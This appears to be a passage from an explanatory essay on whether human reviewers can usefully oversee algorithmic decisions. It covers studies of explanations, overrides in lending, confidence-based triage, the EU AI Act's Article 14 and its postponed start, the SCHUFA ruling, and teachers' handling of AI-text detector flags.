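Matschak and colleagues report that explanations work in two opposing ways. Among people with the same trust in the AI and the same sense of who was responsible, those who found it more transparent were less likely to take bad advice. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with taking more bad advice. Neither attitude was significantly linked to correcting one's own mistakes.

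Only the explanation was randomly assigned, though. The researchers measured trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task, so people may have said they trusted the AI because they had followed it. The correlations in the paper imply that people who saw explanations took bad advice about 0.3 more times on average than the others, and good advice about 0.1 more times. Both differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers added up all the paths in their model, finding the AI transparent was linked almost equally to taking good advice and taking bad advice.

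The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations do harm, and no evidence that they help. Other research is also mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 review of many experiments that found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

### When disagreement improves a decision

A field experiment on lending suggests that explanations help if reviewers have something to check them against. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University, with Hongchang Wang and Yingjie Zhang, describes how loan evaluators first made their own decision on each application, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw an explanation of the recommendation.

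Evaluators and the algorithm made better final decisions together than either did alone. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of the research, reports that showing the algorithm's reasons increased this benefit when evaluators had a lot of information and reduced it when they had little. Similarly, a teacher who has a student's drafts may be able to use a list of suspicious sentences, while one who has only the essay may only be persuaded by it.

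Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* says loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations, but its experiment didn't compare encouraged evaluators with others. It also didn't test whether deciding first helps, because everyone did so.

The algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from a small number of well-chosen overrides. Evaluators were best at choosing what to override when the algorithm's stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. For example, if an algorithm is correct on 90 of 100 loans, an evaluator who overrides eight recommendations, six of which were wrong, raises the total to 94. An evaluator who overrides 30 might catch eight of the ten errors but would also reverse 22 correct recommendations, lowering the total to 76.

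The teams rejected fewer good applicants without approving many more who later defaulted. Lu calls this a gain in fairness, since a wrongful rejection harms someone who deserved the loan, but it isn't a comparison between groups. His summary describes a related experiment in which the gap between men and women shrank when evaluators had both extensive information and the algorithm's explanations.

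A school could also seek a second opinion from someone likely to disagree with the flag. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) propose software that predicts which expert is likely to dispute an algorithm's assessment and suggests consulting that expert. In a misconduct office, a colleague who knows how second-language students write might be a better second reader than one who usually agrees with the detector.

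### Leaving confident cases to the software

These remedies all assume that a person reviews every flagged case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ask which cases people should review. They had 1,501 Americans judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, 30 statements each. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the internet, and earned more for being right.

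For each level of AI confidence, the method compares how often the software would be right on its own with how often people are right after seeing the AI's estimate. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true. If its estimates are accurate on average, software that answers "true" will be right 90% of the time. If people who see that estimate are right less often than that, the software should decide alone.

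At an AI estimate of 50%, software alone would be right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had just agreed with the AI. The best arrangement was therefore to let the software decide outside that range, and to give people the cases inside it along with the AI's estimate. The results predicted these levels of accuracy:

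| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 67.3% |
| Software, every case | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| Software if confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.8% |
| Software if confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 75.1% |

The researchers then tested the four arrangements that involve people on new participants. The results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions, and the last two arrangements were statistically indistinguishable. So once the software had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate on the rest added almost nothing, because an uncertain estimate gives them little information.

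People did badly on cases where the AI was confident, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. They gave the AI's estimate about the right weight, whereas the radiologists in the earlier X-ray study gave it too little. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%, but this did little to worsen their judgments.

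In other work, the loss of effort matters more. Dell'Acqua (*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*) hired 181 recruiters to review 44 CVs and found that they could be more accurate with a less precise AI, because they tried harder. People also add more when they know things the software doesn't. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, 2026) found that loan officers at a small-business lender improved on an AI's recommendations more when they had gathered information that doesn't fit in a database, and less when they were mentally tired. Fact-checkers working from a single sentence don't have this extra information, so the cut-offs of 33% and 69% don't carry over to teachers or caseworkers.

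### Why confident accusations are different

The fact-checking design treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a university applied the design's upper cut-off to cheating, software would penalise students who had a 31% chance of being innocent. A university that thinks a false penalty is nine times as bad as a missed cheat should penalise only when it is more than 90% sure.

Even a strict cut-off can be unfair to a group. Suppose software gives 1,000 students a 97% chance of having cheated, and 970 of them did. In one group, 792 of 800 are guilty, and in a smaller group, 178 of 200. The score is accurate overall, yet 11% of the accused students in the smaller group are innocent, compared with 1% in the larger one. Checking accuracy for each group would reveal this gap, but only if the university knew who had cheated.

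An accused student may also have evidence that wasn't analyzed, such as drafts or a message to technical support, so the software's confidence can't reflect it. Human review lets the student present this evidence and requires the university to explain its decision to someone who can dispute it. These are reasons to hold a hearing even if reviewers make more mistakes than the software, though some students who cheated will persuade reviewers to clear them.

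A university can still save most of the work by automating only the decisions that favour the student. Purdue's course staff did this by not reviewing students with low suspicion scores. The resulting mistakes are missed cases of cheating, and staff can estimate how many there are by randomly checking unflagged students. With dropout warnings, however, automatically clearing a pupil is the harmful decision, because that pupil may get no help.

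### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

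Article 14 is one of the few laws that mention the problem, but awareness is a modest remedy. Participants in the third warning experiment still got a third of the misleading images wrong just after reading that AI makes mistakes. Article 14 doesn't require a company to show that reviewers catch errors in practice. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

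The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes matching a face from a camera against a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt the police where they consider this requirement disproportionate. In Detroit, two analysts and a manager wrongly agreed on Porcha Woodruff's photograph, so adding a second reviewer isn't enough if both reviewers only compare the faces.

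In education, the high-risk list covers software that decides admissions, evaluates learning outcomes, or monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests. Exam proctoring clearly falls under the last category. AI-text detectors are harder to classify, because an essay written at home isn't obviously a test. A detector whose score feeds into the mark might count as evaluating learning outcomes, but one that only prompts a conversation might not.

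None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the uses covered by the delay.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that software makes alone. If such a decision seriously affects someone, it is generally unlawful unless a law, a contract or the person's explicit consent permits it. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

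In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

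The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise have no way to demand an explanation of the score, because the bank couldn't give one and the company that could would have no duty to.

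Whether this ruling applies depends on how decision-makers behave, not just on whether a human is involved. A university would look a lot like the bank if it penalised every student above a set detector score, but not if its staff dismissed many flags after reading the drafts. Reviewers who follow a very accurate score almost every time, with good reason, could also fall under the ruling. Courts would still have to decide whether it extends from credit to cheating.

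### Can human oversight excuse bad software?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, thinks rules like Article 14 can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most people can't do what the policies require. The promise of a human check then makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software, and lets them blame the caseworker when it fails. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

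One part of his argument has some support from banking. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment with a large European savings bank. Customers were more likely to follow AI-generated investment advice when a human banker had the final say, and the banker's involvement didn't lower the quality of the advice. The customers' greater trust did no apparent harm because the advice was sound, but a human's sign-off could presumably also make people trust a bad risk score.

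The evidence on whether people can oversee software is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Allegheny County's screeners followed the score less often when a fault had made it wrong, and children in Colorado seem to have been safer when workers could see a score and overrule it. Green could reply that an agency should have results like these before it relies on human oversight.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that, besides human oversight, it requires companies to test their systems' accuracy, manage risks and examine training data for bias, so a human reviewer isn't supposed to make up for a tool that fails those tests. How well this works will depend on enforcement. Vicente and Matute, drawing on legal scholars, note that current laws don't define adequate supervision or specify the skills an overseer needs. That is a reason to write more specific rules, but it doesn't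 show that removing the human would be safer.

Specific rules can also address reviewers' fear of blame. If a caseworker has to justify only the flags she dismisses, accepting them is safer for her. Requiring a reason whether she accepts or dismisses a flag would remove that difference, but it would add paperwork.

### What staff are told, and what they do

Detector companies and universities mostly advise teachers to treat a score as a lead, look at other evidence and talk to the student. Turnitin has also replaced its less reliable scores, those from 1% to 19%, with an asterisk, so even teachers who haven't read the guidance can't misuse those numbers.

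Some universities have decided that advice isn't enough. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, explaining that students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags. Switching off the detector protects honest students from its wrong flags but also loses the correct ones, and teachers may turn to other detectors, as Ailsa Ostovitz's teacher did, or to their own suspicions.

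No published study appears to have measured how often teachers follow the advice. Teachers vary, and complaints and lawsuits mostly reveal the bad cases, because students rarely complain about a fair investigation. The closest available figures are a few from exam proctoring, which suggest that most flagged sessions go unreviewed.

Schools could collect better figures without an experiment. Many already use writing software that keeps a revision history. If the software also logged when a teacher opened that history, a school could count how many penalties came before anyone had looked at it.
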